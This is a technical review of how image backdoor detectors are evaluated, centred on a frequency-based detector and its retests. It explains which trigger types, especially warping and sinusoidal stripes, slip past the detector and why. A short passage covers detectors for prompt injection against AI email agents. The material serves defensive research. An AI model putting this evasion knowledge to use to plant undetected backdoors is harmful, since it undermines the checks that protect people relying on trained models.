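Arp and colleagues call this test snooping, which means using the test set in experiments before the final evaluation, including to identify useful features or learning algorithms. They found some form of data snooping, at least in part, in 73% of the 30 leading security papers they reviewed. Zeng and colleagues' choice of features is also a concern, because they decided to use frequencies after examining the spectra of the same eight triggers.

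Domain generalisation, a related field, has studied the problem in detail. Researchers train a model on several sources of data, called domains, and test it on a source absent from training. Trigger families can be treated as domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) treat the choice of architecture as part of the learning problem and reject benchmarks that use the test domain to select models. In their experiments, selecting models this way raised average accuracy by about two points. The increase was sometimes far larger. One method's accuracy on coloured handwritten digits rose from 51.8% to 70.2%.

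*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains, because it is harder to fit a choice to all of them than to one. Zeng and colleagues compared their networks on six triggers, but every network did well on four of them, so their choice of network depended almost entirely on the other two, BadNets and the noise in a few pixels.

It is hard to say how much this inflated the results. The six-layer network also had the highest training accuracy, so selecting on that figure alone would have led to the same choice. But Zeng and colleagues wanted the simplest adequate network. Without the test attacks, they could reasonably have stopped at the largest three-layer network, which had little more than a third as many weights as the six-layer one and a training accuracy only 0.28 points lower. They would then have reported a detection rate of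 75.44% for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

Researchers normally avoid this problem by choosing the model on a separate validation set, as Arp and colleagues recommend. For a backdoor detector, though, a validation set of fresh random edits would show only whether the detector had memorised its training images. It would contain the same mixture of edits as the training set, so it would not show whether the detector misses other kinds of trigger.

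### Leaving out a whole family

A stricter test would hold out one trigger family at a time and choose the detector using only the others. Suppose that researchers have simulated and real versions of five families: patches, overlays, noise, warping and colour quantisation. To test whether a detector can catch patches without having trained on them, they would take the following steps:

1. Remove every patch-like edit from the training set, including both white and coloured blocks.
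2. Set aside one of the four remaining families, such as warping, and train each candidate architecture on the other three. Measure how well each candidate detects real warping triggers, and repeat with overlays, noise and colour quantisation in turn.
3. Choose the architecture, length of training and detection threshold that did best on average, and retrain on all four families.
4. Test the finished detector once on real patch triggers, and report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

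They would then repeat the procedure with each of the other families in place of patches. With the eight architectures in the table above, this would take 85 training runs. Comparing the candidates would take 80, because each architecture would be trained once for each of the ten ways to leave out two of the five families. Training the final detectors would take the other five. That is manageable for networks with fewer than 400,000 weights. By comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for their study.

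The trigger families need to differ in the traces they leave as well as in name. If the researchers removed blocks from training but kept noise confined to a few neighbouring pixels, the detector could still learn how a small patch changes the spectrum, and the test would be easier than it appeared.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that this way of choosing a model gave worse results than choosing one with a validation set drawn from the training domains. For ordinary training, average accuracy was 63.8% instead of 67.0%. Most of the gap came from the coloured digits, an artificial dataset in which the link between image and label changes between domains. On their other six datasets, the averages were 68.7% and 69.5%.

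The lowest detection rate across the held-out families matters at least as much as those averages, because attackers will look for a trigger family that the detector misses rather than pick one at random. A detector that catches every attack from four families and none from the fifth should not get credit for an 80% detection rate.

### What defence papers usually test

Zeng and colleagues' tests were broader than most. They used eight triggers, though not all of them on each of their three datasets. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at nine leading AI and security conferences, and found that a typical paper tested one to five attacks on three datasets.

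The most common attacks in these 183 papers were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017. Abad and colleagues call SIG the newest of the five most common attacks and date it to 2021, but Barni and colleagues published it in 2019. Most of the triggers were visible and came with false labels. Only 9 papers reported how well the attacks were hidden, and about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

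The datasets were similarly limited. CIFAR-10 was the most common, and only about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues are inconsistent about how limited the datasets were. In their introduction, they write that over 73% of defences were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but in their conclusion they make the much stronger claim that 73% used only those two.

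They mainly recommend making tests more diverse rather than adding more of the same. They suggest attacks that are hard to detect in different ways, including some hidden in the frequency domain. Zeng and colleagues' eight triggers fall short of this standard because all eight have the high-frequency traces that the detector looks for. Zeng's team tested a smooth trigger separately, and on German traffic signs the original detector caught only 55.31% of the images with it.

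Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on 15 defences, which did not include the frequency detector. The kind of trigger made little difference to the better defences on MNIST, but a large difference on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Several defences that worked against patches failed against Narcissus, an attack that keeps the correct labels.

Success against a harder attack did not guarantee success against an easier one either. One clustering defence left BadNets with a 93.8% success rate on CIFAR-100, so Abad and colleagues recommend testing simple attacks as well as difficult ones. They used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this may have understated how well some defences can work.

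They also repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence. The attack success rate varied considerably between runs for more than half of the defences. Zeng and colleagues gave only one result for each architecture, so some of the 13-point gap between their five-layer and six-layer networks may be due to chance.

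## Does the detector catch kinds of trigger that its training data did not imitate?

Zeng and colleagues did not test their detector on warping, colour quantisation, sinusoidal stripes or the hidden patterns of ISSBA, but other researchers have since done so while evaluating their own defences. The detector stopped some of these triggers almost completely, although none of its training edits imitated how they work. It was nearly useless against warping in every retest, and the results for ISSBA conflicted.

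### Six attacks in *SCALE-UP*

In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the frequency detector with a new method that brightens an image and checks whether the victim model's prediction changes. They planted six kinds of backdoor in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. Each attack worked on at least 97% of triggered images.

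Their test set contained every poisoned and clean image twice, once as it was and once with slight random noise added. They added the noisy copies so that no defence could do well merely by fitting the original test images. For the frequency detector, they followed the code that Zeng's team published, but they did not say which clean images they trained it on. The table gives the detector's AUROC.

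| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.891 | 0.864 |
| Label-consistent (patch, with labels left correct) | 0.889 | 0.859 |
| "Physical" patch | 0.881 | 0.864 |
| Universal perturbation (one optimised noise pattern for all images) | 0.851 | 0.837 |
| ISSBA | 0.497 | 0.540 |
| WaNet | 0.461 | 0.428 |

The scores fall into two groups with nothing in between. The four triggers in the upper group are patches or noise, which the training edits imitate fairly well. ISSBA and WaNet work differently, and the detector did no better than chance on either. Its score for WaNet is below 0.5, so it rated warped images as slightly less likely to be poisoned than clean ones.

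Guo and colleagues repeated the Tiny ImageNet test with a different victim network. The frequency detector's scores for five of the six attacks stayed the same to three decimal places, as expected, because the detector does not use the victim network. Its score for the universal perturbation fell from 0.837 to 0.827, probably because the attacker optimises that pattern against a particular network.

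On these results alone, the detector would seem to catch only what its training data imitated.

### Twelve attacks in *BaDExpert*

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, got a more favourable result. They ran a pretrained detector released by Zeng's team as a filter in front of the victim model, so an attack succeeded only if the triggered image passed the filter and then fooled the model. They were also testing their own defence, which compares the victim model with a copy that has unlearned its normal task, but they report tuning the older defences where necessary to get the best overall results from them.

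The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, before and after filtering, for the nine attacks that plant the backdoor during training. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 |
| Trojan patch | 99.9 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | 99.9 / 3.6 | not tested |
| Hello Kitty blend | 91.9 / 10.8 | 97.5 / 7.8 |
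| Dynamic | 99.1 / 0.4 | 100 / 12.0 |
| ISSBA | 99.9 / 0.0 | not tested |
| BPP (colour quantisation) | 99.8 / 0.0 | not tested |
| SIG (sinusoidal stripes) | 82.7 / 43.5 | not tested |
| WaNet (warping) | 93.7 / 86.5 | 91.4 / 61.8 |

Dividing the second number by the first gives roughly the share of working triggers that got past the filter. On CIFAR-10 this share was 92% for warping, 53% for the stripes and 12% for Hello Kitty. Three other attacks planted the backdoor in an already trained model. The share was again 12% for the one that reused the Hello Kitty picture, and zero for the other two.

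The filter rejected about 3% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures that the model would otherwise have classified correctly. On traffic signs it rejected about a third, and accuracy on clean signs fell from 97.1% to 65.0%. One of Zeng and colleagues' own tests on signs implies a much lower false alarm rate, about 12%. If the released detector was trained only on CIFAR-10, it may have classified ordinary traffic signs as abnormal, but Xie and colleagues do not say what it was trained on.

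On signs, the detector was no more likely to reject a WaNet-warped image than a clean one. It rejected 32% of the warped images that had triggered the attack and 33% of the correctly classified clean images. Filtering lowered the attack success rate by 30 points, but with this many false alarms, the drop is not evidence of partial protection.

Xie and colleagues also calculated AUROC using noisy copies, as Guo and colleagues had done, but those scores cluster just below a ceiling of about 0.75, and the differences between triggers are less clear. WaNet still scores lowest, at 0.628, and SIG second lowest, at 0.680.

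### More datasets and larger pictures

In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the detector on five datasets, with two victim networks for each. The table shows the detector's AUROC for the first network. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet200 has larger ones in 200 classes. In LIRA, the attacker trains a generator of faint, image-specific noise together with the victim model.

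| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.710 | 0.526 |
| Blend | 0.966 | 0.961 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Dynamic | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.925 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIRA | 0.912 | 0.954 | 0.595 | 0.960 | 0.979 |
| ISSBA | 0.896 | 0.889 | 0.544 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| WaNet | 0.566 | 0.440 | 0.483 | 0.655 | 0.484 |

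The detector again scored lowest on warping in every dataset. With the second network, its warping scores ranged from 0.426 to 0.631. Liu and colleagues also tested the smooth trigger that Zeng's team had designed against the detector. The detector scored surprisingly well on this trigger when they ranked images instead of using its yes-or-no decisions.

The BadNets row is the most unexpected. The training data included white and coloured blocks, yet the detector was barely better than chance at finding a patch on ImageNet200. Picture size may explain this. A patch of fixed size and contrast adds a fixed amount of energy, and a picture 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many DCT coefficients as one 32 pixels wide, so the patch adds on average 49 times less energy to each coefficient.

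This can't be the whole explanation, because Zeng and colleagues' detector caught 96.9% of white squares on 224-pixel face images. Their squares may have been larger, or their detector may have been better suited to faces. Either way, a detector can miss a kind of trigger that closely matches one of its training edits.

Results can also vary within a family, which a single score for "learned noise" would hide. On the same traffic signs, the detector's AUROC on LIRA was 0.595 when the attacker trained the noise with one victim network and 0.870 with the other.

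*BeniFul* (Li, Zhang and Ma, 2024) later retested the detector and also found that it did poorly on warping. With the pictures enlarged to 128×128, its AUROC for WaNet, the warping attack, was 0.588 on CIFAR-10 and 0.628 on Tiny ImageNet. It scored 0.897 and 0.859 on a nine-pixel patch, and 0.883 and 0.819 on an optimised noise pattern. Its highest scores, 0.979 and 0.938, were for a blend with Gaussian noise, which is nearly the same as one of the detector's training edits.

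### The conflict over ISSBA

On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues found that the detector could not tell ISSBA images from clean ones, but Xie and colleagues found that it filtered out every successful attack. Yiming Li, who helped develop ISSBA, co-authored both papers, so unfamiliarity with the attack is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The difference in metric does not explain the disagreement over ISSBA. Xie and colleagues reported AUROC as well as attack success, and ISSBA scored 0.751 on their test set, the same as BadNets. Guo and colleagues' AUROC of 0.497 is also hard to reconcile with good filtering. Half of their clean test images had no added noise. If the detector had ranked every ISSBA image above all of those, the AUROC would have been at least 0.5. It would have been as low as 0.5 only if every noisy clean image had outranked every ISSBA image, including the ISSBA images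 with the same kind of noise.

Image size does not explain it either, at least on CIFAR-10, where the original pictures are 32×32 in both studies. The size at which each team generated the hidden patterns could still matter, because a pattern drawn on a larger picture would lose some of its finest detail when the picture was shrunk. However, neither team describes drawing patterns on larger pictures and then shrinking them.

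The two studies probably used different detectors. Xie and colleagues downloaded a trained one, while Guo and colleagues say only that they followed the published code. Both teams prepared their test sets in the same way, yet the score on BadNets was 0.891 in one study and 0.751 in the other, which would be odd if the detectors were identical. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of eight architectures showed that differences between detectors can greatly affect how well they detect individual triggers.

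The ISSBA images may have differed too, because a neural network produces the hidden patterns and two versions of that network could leave different traces. Results for STRIP, an overlay method that doesn't look at frequencies, weakly suggest this. The two teams' AUROC figures for STRIP nearly agree on BadNets (0.989 and 0.991) and WaNet (0.475 and 0.498) but differ on ISSBA (0.498 and 0.681). However, they also differ by about 0.09 on the label-consistent attack.

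Detection of ISSBA can succeed or fail even within a single study. Liu and colleagues report high scores for it on four datasets, in line with Xie and colleagues' results, but only 0.544 on traffic signs, close to what Guo and colleagues found on photographs.

Testing Xie and colleagues' detector on Guo and colleagues' ISSBA images would largely settle whether the images or the detectors explain the different results. If it also missed them, the images would be responsible. Until someone runs this test, ISSBA is poor evidence for or against transfer.

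### Why quantisation transfers and warping does not

BPP is the clearest case of the detector catching a kind of trigger that its training data did not imitate. BPP reduces the number of colours in an image, which none of the five training edits does, yet the filter cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to zero. This is probably because of how BPP hides its rounding.

BPP scatters its rounding errors among neighbouring pixels. In the simplest version of this technique, the whole error moves to the next pixel in the row. If e(n) is the error from rounding pixel n, the change that remains in the image is

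e(n) − e(n − 1).

When the individual errors behave like random noise with energy S at every frequency, the energy of this difference at frequency k in a row of N pixels is about

4 sin²(πk / 2N) · S.

The factor is almost zero at the lowest frequencies, 2 in the middle of the range and nearly 4 at the highest. Spreading the error therefore moves it into the high frequencies, where photographs have little energy. Dividing the error among several neighbours has a similar effect.

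The detector had not seen BPP's mechanism in training, but the trace BPP leaves resembles the Gaussian noise in the training data, with even more of its energy at high frequencies. The result is therefore not evidence that the detector can recognise an unfamiliar trace. It is still useful to a defender, who does not have to think of every method an attacker might use.

Detection probably transfers to the Dynamic attack for a similar reason. The frequency detector examines each image separately, so the pattern does not have to repeat across images as long as each version has enough abrupt edges.

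Warping usually has the opposite effect on the spectrum. A program that bends an image must estimate values that fall between the original pixels, and it commonly does so by averaging neighbours. Suppose that part of a picture moves sideways by half a pixel. Each new pixel is then the mean of two old ones, which multiplies the energy at frequency k by about

cos²(πk / 2N).

Slow waves are almost unaffected, waves in the middle of the range lose half their energy, and the fastest waves lose more than 99%. A row of pixels alternating between black and white would turn uniformly grey. The loss across a whole warped image is smaller, because some parts move by less than half a pixel or by nearly a whole one.

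A detector that learned to associate poisoning with extra high frequencies would therefore tend to rate a warped image as cleaner than the original. This fits the AUROCs below 0.5, which include both of Guo and colleagues' results for warping and six of Liu and colleagues' ten. The other results, including those of Xie and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, are between about 0.51 and 0.66, so some warped images must have had a faint trace that the detector could use.

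The detector caught about half of SIG's sinusoidal stripes, an intermediate result. Ignoring clipping, stripes that vary only from left to right can change at most 32 of the 1,024 frequency coefficients in each colour channel of a 32×32 image. A random block or added noise changes far more. A network trained on blocks and noise may respond weakly to a strong change in so few coefficients, especially if the stripes are wide, which puts the change at a low frequency.

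Slow waves may not be the problem, however. In *Don't FREAK Out*, Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues describe the SIG wave as high-frequency and suggest that this is why their own detector caught 84.5% of SIG images, with a false alarm rate of 4.7%. Their method measures which frequencies most affect the victim model's prediction, so their result is not a retest of Zeng and colleagues' detector.

The two descriptions may refer to different waves, or to the same wave at different picture sizes. Six full cycles across a picture 32 pixels wide would appear near frequency 12 out of 31, in the middle of the range. Across 224 pixels, they would appear near frequency 12 out of 223, which is very low. The SIG result shows that a periodic overlay can often escape the frequency detector, but because neither team states how many cycles it used, it doesn't show which frequencies are hardest to detect.

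Hammoud and colleagues' method also had trouble with warping. It flagged 2.3% of WaNet images and 2.0% of clean ones, even though it had access to the victim model. It caught only 9.1% of Blend images, which the frequency detector usually finds easily. Two detectors that both use frequencies can therefore miss different triggers, depending on what they measure and what data they learned from.

### Physical and everyday objects

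Two of the retests include an attack labelled "physical", but neither used photographs of real objects as triggers. Guo and colleagues class theirs as a patch attack, designed to keep working when the patch's position or appearance changes. On Tiny ImageNet, the detector's AUROC was 0.864 for this attack, the same as for BadNets, so the result mainly confirms that the detector can find digital patches.

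Li and colleagues simulated physical conditions by randomly changing brightness and contrast and applying affine transformations, such as rotation or stretching. The detector's AUROC was 0.838 on CIFAR-10 and 0.882 on Tiny ImageNet. Rotating a digital image can leave blank corners with sharp borders. These borders may have helped the detector, but a real change of lighting or camera angle would not produce them.

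A defender cannot use these figures to predict how the detector would handle a photograph of a person wearing sunglasses as the trigger. The same lens and sensor capture the sunglasses and the face, and no pasted edge separates the two. The sunglasses do have sharp outlines, but so do many harmless things in photographs. The detector would probably flag such a picture about as often as any other portrait with glasses, so its detection rate would be close to its false alarm rate.

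Objects of this kind are a realistic threat, although they are less dependable than digital triggers. Abbasi and colleagues note that the objects' success depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality. They also describe attacks that use reflections as triggers. A reflection added by software is much like a blend of two photographs, which the training edits imitate, but a reflection photographed in a real window involves no editing.

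Detection also depends on when the defender uses the detector. Gu and colleagues' network learned its trigger from edited pictures and later responded to a real Post-it note. A detector that screened the training set might have found the edited pictures, but one that checked only the camera's images would have had no editing to find. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers wearing the trigger objects and used those photographs for training as well, so their attack leaves no editing to find at either stage.

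Photographs of people with real trigger objects, such as sunglasses, would make a better test than a simulated physical attack. Researchers could photograph the same people with and without each object, using the same camera and lighting, and compare how often the detector flags the two sets. They would also need photographs of people with harmless accessories, because a detector that flagged every pair of glasses would appear to catch the sunglasses trigger.

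## Does the detector recognise poisoning, or any edited image?

Zeng and colleagues trained the frequency detector to separate altered pictures from unaltered ones, but most altered pictures are harmless. Each of the five training edits also resembles something found in ordinary pictures. A white block looks like a caption box, and a coloured block looks like a sticker or a logo. Cameras add random noise in poor light, and many photos contain natural shadows. A blend looks like a photo agency's watermark or a reflection in a window. Ordinary processing also changes the high frequencies. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail but can leave faint edges between the 8×8-pixel blocks it works on.

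A detector that examines only the image cannot fully distinguish poisoning from harmless editing, because the same yellow square is an attack on a network that has learned it as a trigger and harmless to every other network. At best, the detector can tell that someone edited the image, which is useful only if harmless edits are rare or leave different traces from those left by triggers.

Zeng and colleagues did not test the detector on harmless edits. The clean half of each test set was untouched pictures, which in the main tests came from the same collection as the training pictures. Their main results therefore measure the detector's false alarm rate under favourable conditions.

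### Recovering the false alarm rates

Zeng and colleagues did not publish false alarm rates, but on a test set that is half clean and half poisoned, the rate in per cent is

F = 100 − (2A − D),

where A is the accuracy and D is the detection rate. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this gives 100 − (2 × 94.10 − 90.50) = 2.3%.

The clean pictures do not depend on the trigger, so every trigger on the same dataset should give the same percentage. All seven triggers on CIFAR-10 give 2.3%, and all seven on German traffic signs (GTSRB) give 12.1%. On PubFig faces, five of the six triggers give 1.4% or 1.5%. The exception is the GAN trigger, whose doubtful accuracy figure would imply 12.1%.

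### A new dataset can look like an attack

Zeng and colleagues also applied detectors to datasets they had not been trained on, including TSRD, a collection of 4,170 Chinese traffic signs. They then took 100 clean pictures from the new dataset, made an altered copy of each, and trained each detector further on the resulting 200 images, which they kept out of the test.

The table shows the false alarm rates implied by their figures, along with the lowest detection rate for any trigger, before and after this fine-tuning. All numbers are percentages.

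| Training data | Test data | False alarms | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 63.2 / 17.1 | 96.2 / 45.7 |
| GTSRB | TSRD | 70.9 / 33.1 | 86.8 / 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 75.7 / 24.8 | 86.4 / 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 and GTSRB | TSRD | 61.3 / 29.2 | 89.7 / 89.8 |

Without fine-tuning, every detector flagged most of the clean pictures, so the high detection rates in these tests are much less impressive than they look. A program that flagged 63% of pictures at random would also catch about 63% of the poisoned ones.

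The detector trained on German traffic signs flagged 71% of clean Chinese traffic signs. Differences in cameras, lighting, cropping, compression or resizing could all contribute, and the tests do not separate their effects. Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing what happens when a defender switches to a new camera.

Fine-tuning helped considerably but still left false alarm rates of 17% to 33%. It also requires 100 pictures that the defender knows to be clean. Zeng and colleagues argue that a defender who operates the model can collect these from the model's inputs. That is reasonable, but someone would have to check the pictures first, and people often miss the subtler triggers.

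The improvement on German signs came with a sharp drop in detection of the Hello Kitty blend, from 96.18% to 45.67%, while the other six triggers stayed above 95%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 and the German signs are too different, and that the problem disappeared on the Chinese signs because CIFAR-10 is more similar to them. The false alarm rates offer little support for this. Before fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 detector wrongly flagged 75.7% of the clean Chinese signs and 63.2% of the German ones, but one would expect fewer false alarms on the Chinese signs if they were closer to its training data.

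The small fine-tuning set may be a better explanation. If the five edits were equally common, only about 20 of its 100 pictures were blends. A blend of two small, blurry signs can look much like an ordinary sign, so the detector could have learned to accept faint blends while learning to accept clean signs. Repeating the fine-tuning with different sets of 100 pictures would show whether the drop was due to the particular pictures chosen.

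Two rows of the published results for the fine-tuned detector on German signs don't fit the formula. The blend row implies 16.7% false alarms instead of 17.1%, a minor discrepancy. The row for Nature, the trigger that pastes in an ordinary picture, implies only 9.0%. Its accuracy of 94.03% can't be right if the clean pictures were the same as in the other rows, because with 17.1% false alarms even perfect detection would give only 91.5% accuracy. The correct figure is probably about 90%.

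Zeng and colleagues also concluded that a larger training set makes a detector transfer better. They wrote that the CIFAR-10 detector was usually more accurate on the Chinese signs than the GTSRB detector, which had fewer training pictures. Their results show this for four of the five triggers after fine-tuning, but for only one before it. Combining the two training sets raised average accuracy before fine-tuning to 66.4%, from 60.0% for CIFAR-10 alone and 61.3% for GTSRB alone. After fine-tuning, the combined detector averaged 83.8%, slightly below the CIFAR-10 detector's 84.1%. More data therefore seems to help a defender who has no clean pictures from the new source, but there is little sign that it helps one who has 100.

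### How many flagged pictures are poisoned?

Even the 2.3% false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 produces more false alarms than correct detections when few pictures are poisoned. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 pictures in a training set, or 1%, contain a trigger. A detector with a 98% detection rate would flag 490 of these. It would also flag 2.3% of the 49,500 clean pictures, or about 1,139, so only 30% of the flagged pictures would be poisoned.

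In general, if a share p of the pictures is poisoned, the poisoned share of the flagged pictures is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F),

with D and F written as fractions. At p = 0.1%, the result is about 4%. In the face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues, with around 50 poisoned pictures among 600,000, it would be about one in 280. And if the false alarm rate were 63%, as for the CIFAR-10 detector on German signs, then 1.5% of the flagged pictures would be poisoned in a set where 1% were poisoned to begin with. The detector would have told the defender almost nothing.

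A defender cleaning a training set could discard all 1,629 flagged pictures in the first example and lose only 3.3% of the data, and a model trained on the rest should be nearly as accurate. But the loss may be uneven across classes, because the detector is probably more likely to flag clean pictures with fine texture, such as foliage or fences. The defender should therefore check that no class has lost too many examples.

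Missing poisoned images is more dangerous here than raising false alarms. Xie and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 80% with only 50 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set. In the example above, the detector would miss about that many if it caught 90.5% of the poisoned images, as it did for BadNets. A defender with plenty of data might therefore lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

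False alarms do much more harm when the detector screens the inputs of a working system. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, it would reject 23 of every 1,000 legitimate pictures. If one input in 10,000 carried a trigger, the system would turn away about 235 legitimate pictures for each attack it stopped. The errors could also affect the same people repeatedly. Someone whose camera takes noisy pictures might have nearly all of them rejected, and taking another picture would not help.

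Xie and colleagues' filter removed about a third of the clean traffic signs. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a detector trained only on CIFAR-10 flagged 63.2% of clean traffic signs, so training on the wrong dataset does not fully explain the losses.

### Why do so many scores stop at 0.75?

Xie and colleagues' filter completely stopped several attacks on CIFAR-10. The detector's AUROC should be close to 1 for such attacks, but it was between 0.749 and 0.751 for seven of the twelve attacks. On traffic signs, the highest AUROC was 0.753.

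The likely reason is that Xie and colleagues measured attack success on ordinary test pictures but calculated AUROC on a set that also included a noisy copy of each picture, as Guo and colleagues had done. The noise has a magnitude of 0.05, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Noisy copies of clean pictures count as clean, although random noise is one of the edits the detector learned to flag.

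Suppose that the detector gives noisy clean pictures the same high scores as poisoned ones. A poisoned picture then outscores an untouched clean picture every time, but against a noisy clean picture it does no better than a coin toss. Half of the clean pictures are of each kind, so

AUROC = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

This is an inference, because Xie and colleagues did not report separate scores for the noisy pictures, but their scoring method makes it more plausible. They scored each image by the difference between the detector's two outputs, which can't exceed 1 if the outputs are probabilities. Poisoned and noisy pictures could both score very near that limit, which would explain why so many attacks have almost the same AUROC.

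The explanation also predicts scores for triggers that the filter only partly stopped. Suppose a share d of the poisoned pictures score as high as noisy ones and the rest score like untouched clean pictures. Counting all the pairings then gives an AUROC of 0.5 + d/4. The share of successful attacks that the filter blocked is an estimate of d.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Share blocked | Predicted AUROC | Reported AUROC |
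|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.750 | 0.751 |
| Label-consistent | 96% | 0.741 | 0.745 |
| Hello Kitty blend | 88% | 0.721 | 0.735 |
| SIG (stripes) | 47% | 0.618 | 0.680 |
| WaNet (warping) | 8% | 0.519 | 0.628 |

The predictions are close for the attacks that the filter mostly stopped but too low for stripes and especially for warping. Both halves of the test set contain noisy copies, so a detector that could not tell warped pictures from clean ones would have an AUROC of 0.5 however it treated the noise. The reported 0.628 means the detector gave warped pictures somewhat higher scores, even though most stayed below its threshold. Liu and colleagues found only a slight difference of this kind, with an AUROC of 0.566 for warping, so the noise explains the ceiling but not the whole pattern.

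Their results support the main point. They list only clean and triggered pictures in their test data, with no noisy copies, and the detector's AUROC for BadNets on CIFAR-10 was 0.989. But they trained their own version of the detector, with a larger network, so the absence of noise may not be the only reason for the higher score.

Guo and colleagues' own results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Their detector's AUROC for BadNets on CIFAR-10 was 0.891 on the same kind of noisy test set, so it must have ranked poisoned pictures above noisy clean ones at least 78% of the time. The test set therefore limits AUROC to 0.75 only for a detector that scores the two kinds of picture alike, and Guo and colleagues' version evidently did not. Recalculating the AUROC of Xie and colleagues' detector without the noisy copies could show whether the explanation is right.

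If the inference is right, the noisy copies are the most direct evidence that the detector recognises editing rather than poisoning, because adding slight noise to a clean picture was enough to make it score like an attack.

### Moving the threshold or adding harmless edits

A defender who faces too many false alarms could raise the threshold. Xie and colleagues' results on traffic signs suggest that this might work for some triggers. Their AUROC for BadNets was 0.753, which would be hard to reach if the clean signs that the filter rejected scored as high as the poisoned ones. A higher threshold could therefore pass many of those clean signs and still catch the patches. Some detectors that need no simulated triggers set their thresholds from clean data to guarantee a false alarm rate.

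Raising the threshold does not help when harmless and malicious inputs get similar scores. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes this problem for prompt injections, which are passages of text that try to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. When the researchers set a detector's threshold to allow about 5% false alarms on harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, it caught only 36.9% of the attacks in a collection it had not been trained on.

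The alternative is to include harmlessly edited images among the clean training examples. Guo, Liu, Xie and their colleagues did not try this when they retested the frequency detector.

The choice of edits would matter a great deal. If the defender took pictures with random noise and labelled half of them clean and half altered, no classifier could separate the two groups. The detector would become unsure about all noise and might miss triggers made of faint noise. Labelling pictures that contain small white stickers as clean would similarly teach it to ignore BadNets triggers.

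Compression, resizing and brightness changes are safer choices, because the defender can apply them to both clean and altered pictures. Compression would then be equally common in both, so the detector would have to find some other sign of an attack. It might lose some sensitivity to faint triggers, since compression can erase them. Stickers and captions would remain a problem, because they leave the same traces as a patch trigger. To distinguish them from a trigger, the defender would need to test how the victim model responds.

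Attackers have used a similar idea to make backdoors more precise. Wenger and colleagues found that networks backdoored with a bandana trigger sometimes reacted to other accessories. They added correctly labelled photographs of people wearing five other bandanas to the training data and tested the networks again on 26 accessories. False activations fell sharply but did not disappear. The experiment tested backdoored networks rather than a detector, but it shows that training on harmless look-alikes can narrow what a network responds to.

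Researchers have tried the approach on detectors of prompt injection, with mixed results. In the email study, the detection system flagged 6 of 113 harmless prompts when it was trained without such examples, and none when it was trained with them. Its average F1 score rose from 0.038 to 0.451. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. However, the 113 prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training examples, so they did not test the system on unfamiliar harmless text.

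*PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes such a test, in which researchers added 419 harmless prompts containing security-related language to the training data of two detectors. This eliminated false alarms on prompts that followed similar templates, but false alarms persisted among 872 harmless prompts from outside sources. No threshold they tried reduced the false alarm rate on the outside prompts to 10% while keeping the F1 score on the main test at 0.95 or above.

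An image detector could fail in the same way, learning to accept the harmless edits in its training data but still flagging others. Researchers who add harmless edits should hold some kinds back for testing, just as they hold back trigger families. For example, they could include compressed and resized pictures among the clean training examples, then measure false alarms on pictures from a new camera.

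## Do simulated triggers work better for judging whole models?

A defender can avoid mistaking harmless stickers for triggers by examining the network instead of the picture. But training a detector of backdoored networks also requires examples, which the defender has to invent.

Simulated triggers have worked well for judging whole models, even against some attacks that the simulation left out. Most of those attacks used patches or overlays, though, and a smooth trigger (one with few high frequencies) reversed the detector's judgements.

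### Training on thousands of small networks

Xu and colleagues call their method Meta Neural Trojan Detection. It works as follows:

1. The defender trains 4,096 small networks, called shadow models, to do the same task as the suspect model. Half learn from clean data, and each of the others gets its own random backdoor.
2. The defender feeds the same ten inputs, called queries, to every shadow model and records the outputs. With ten classes, this gives 100 numbers per model.
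3. A further network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell from these numbers whether a shadow model has a backdoor.
4. The defender feeds the ten queries to the suspect model and gives its outputs to the meta-classifier.

The queries begin as random noise. Every step from a query to the final score is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change to any pixel of a query would affect the error, and it adjusts the queries along with the meta-classifier's weights. Without this tuning, the AUROC, now calculated over models instead of images, fell by as much as 30 points. The tuned queries for handwritten digits contained mostly small local patterns. Xu and colleagues think this is because most of the simulated triggers were small patches. If they are right, the queries are fitted to the simulation too.

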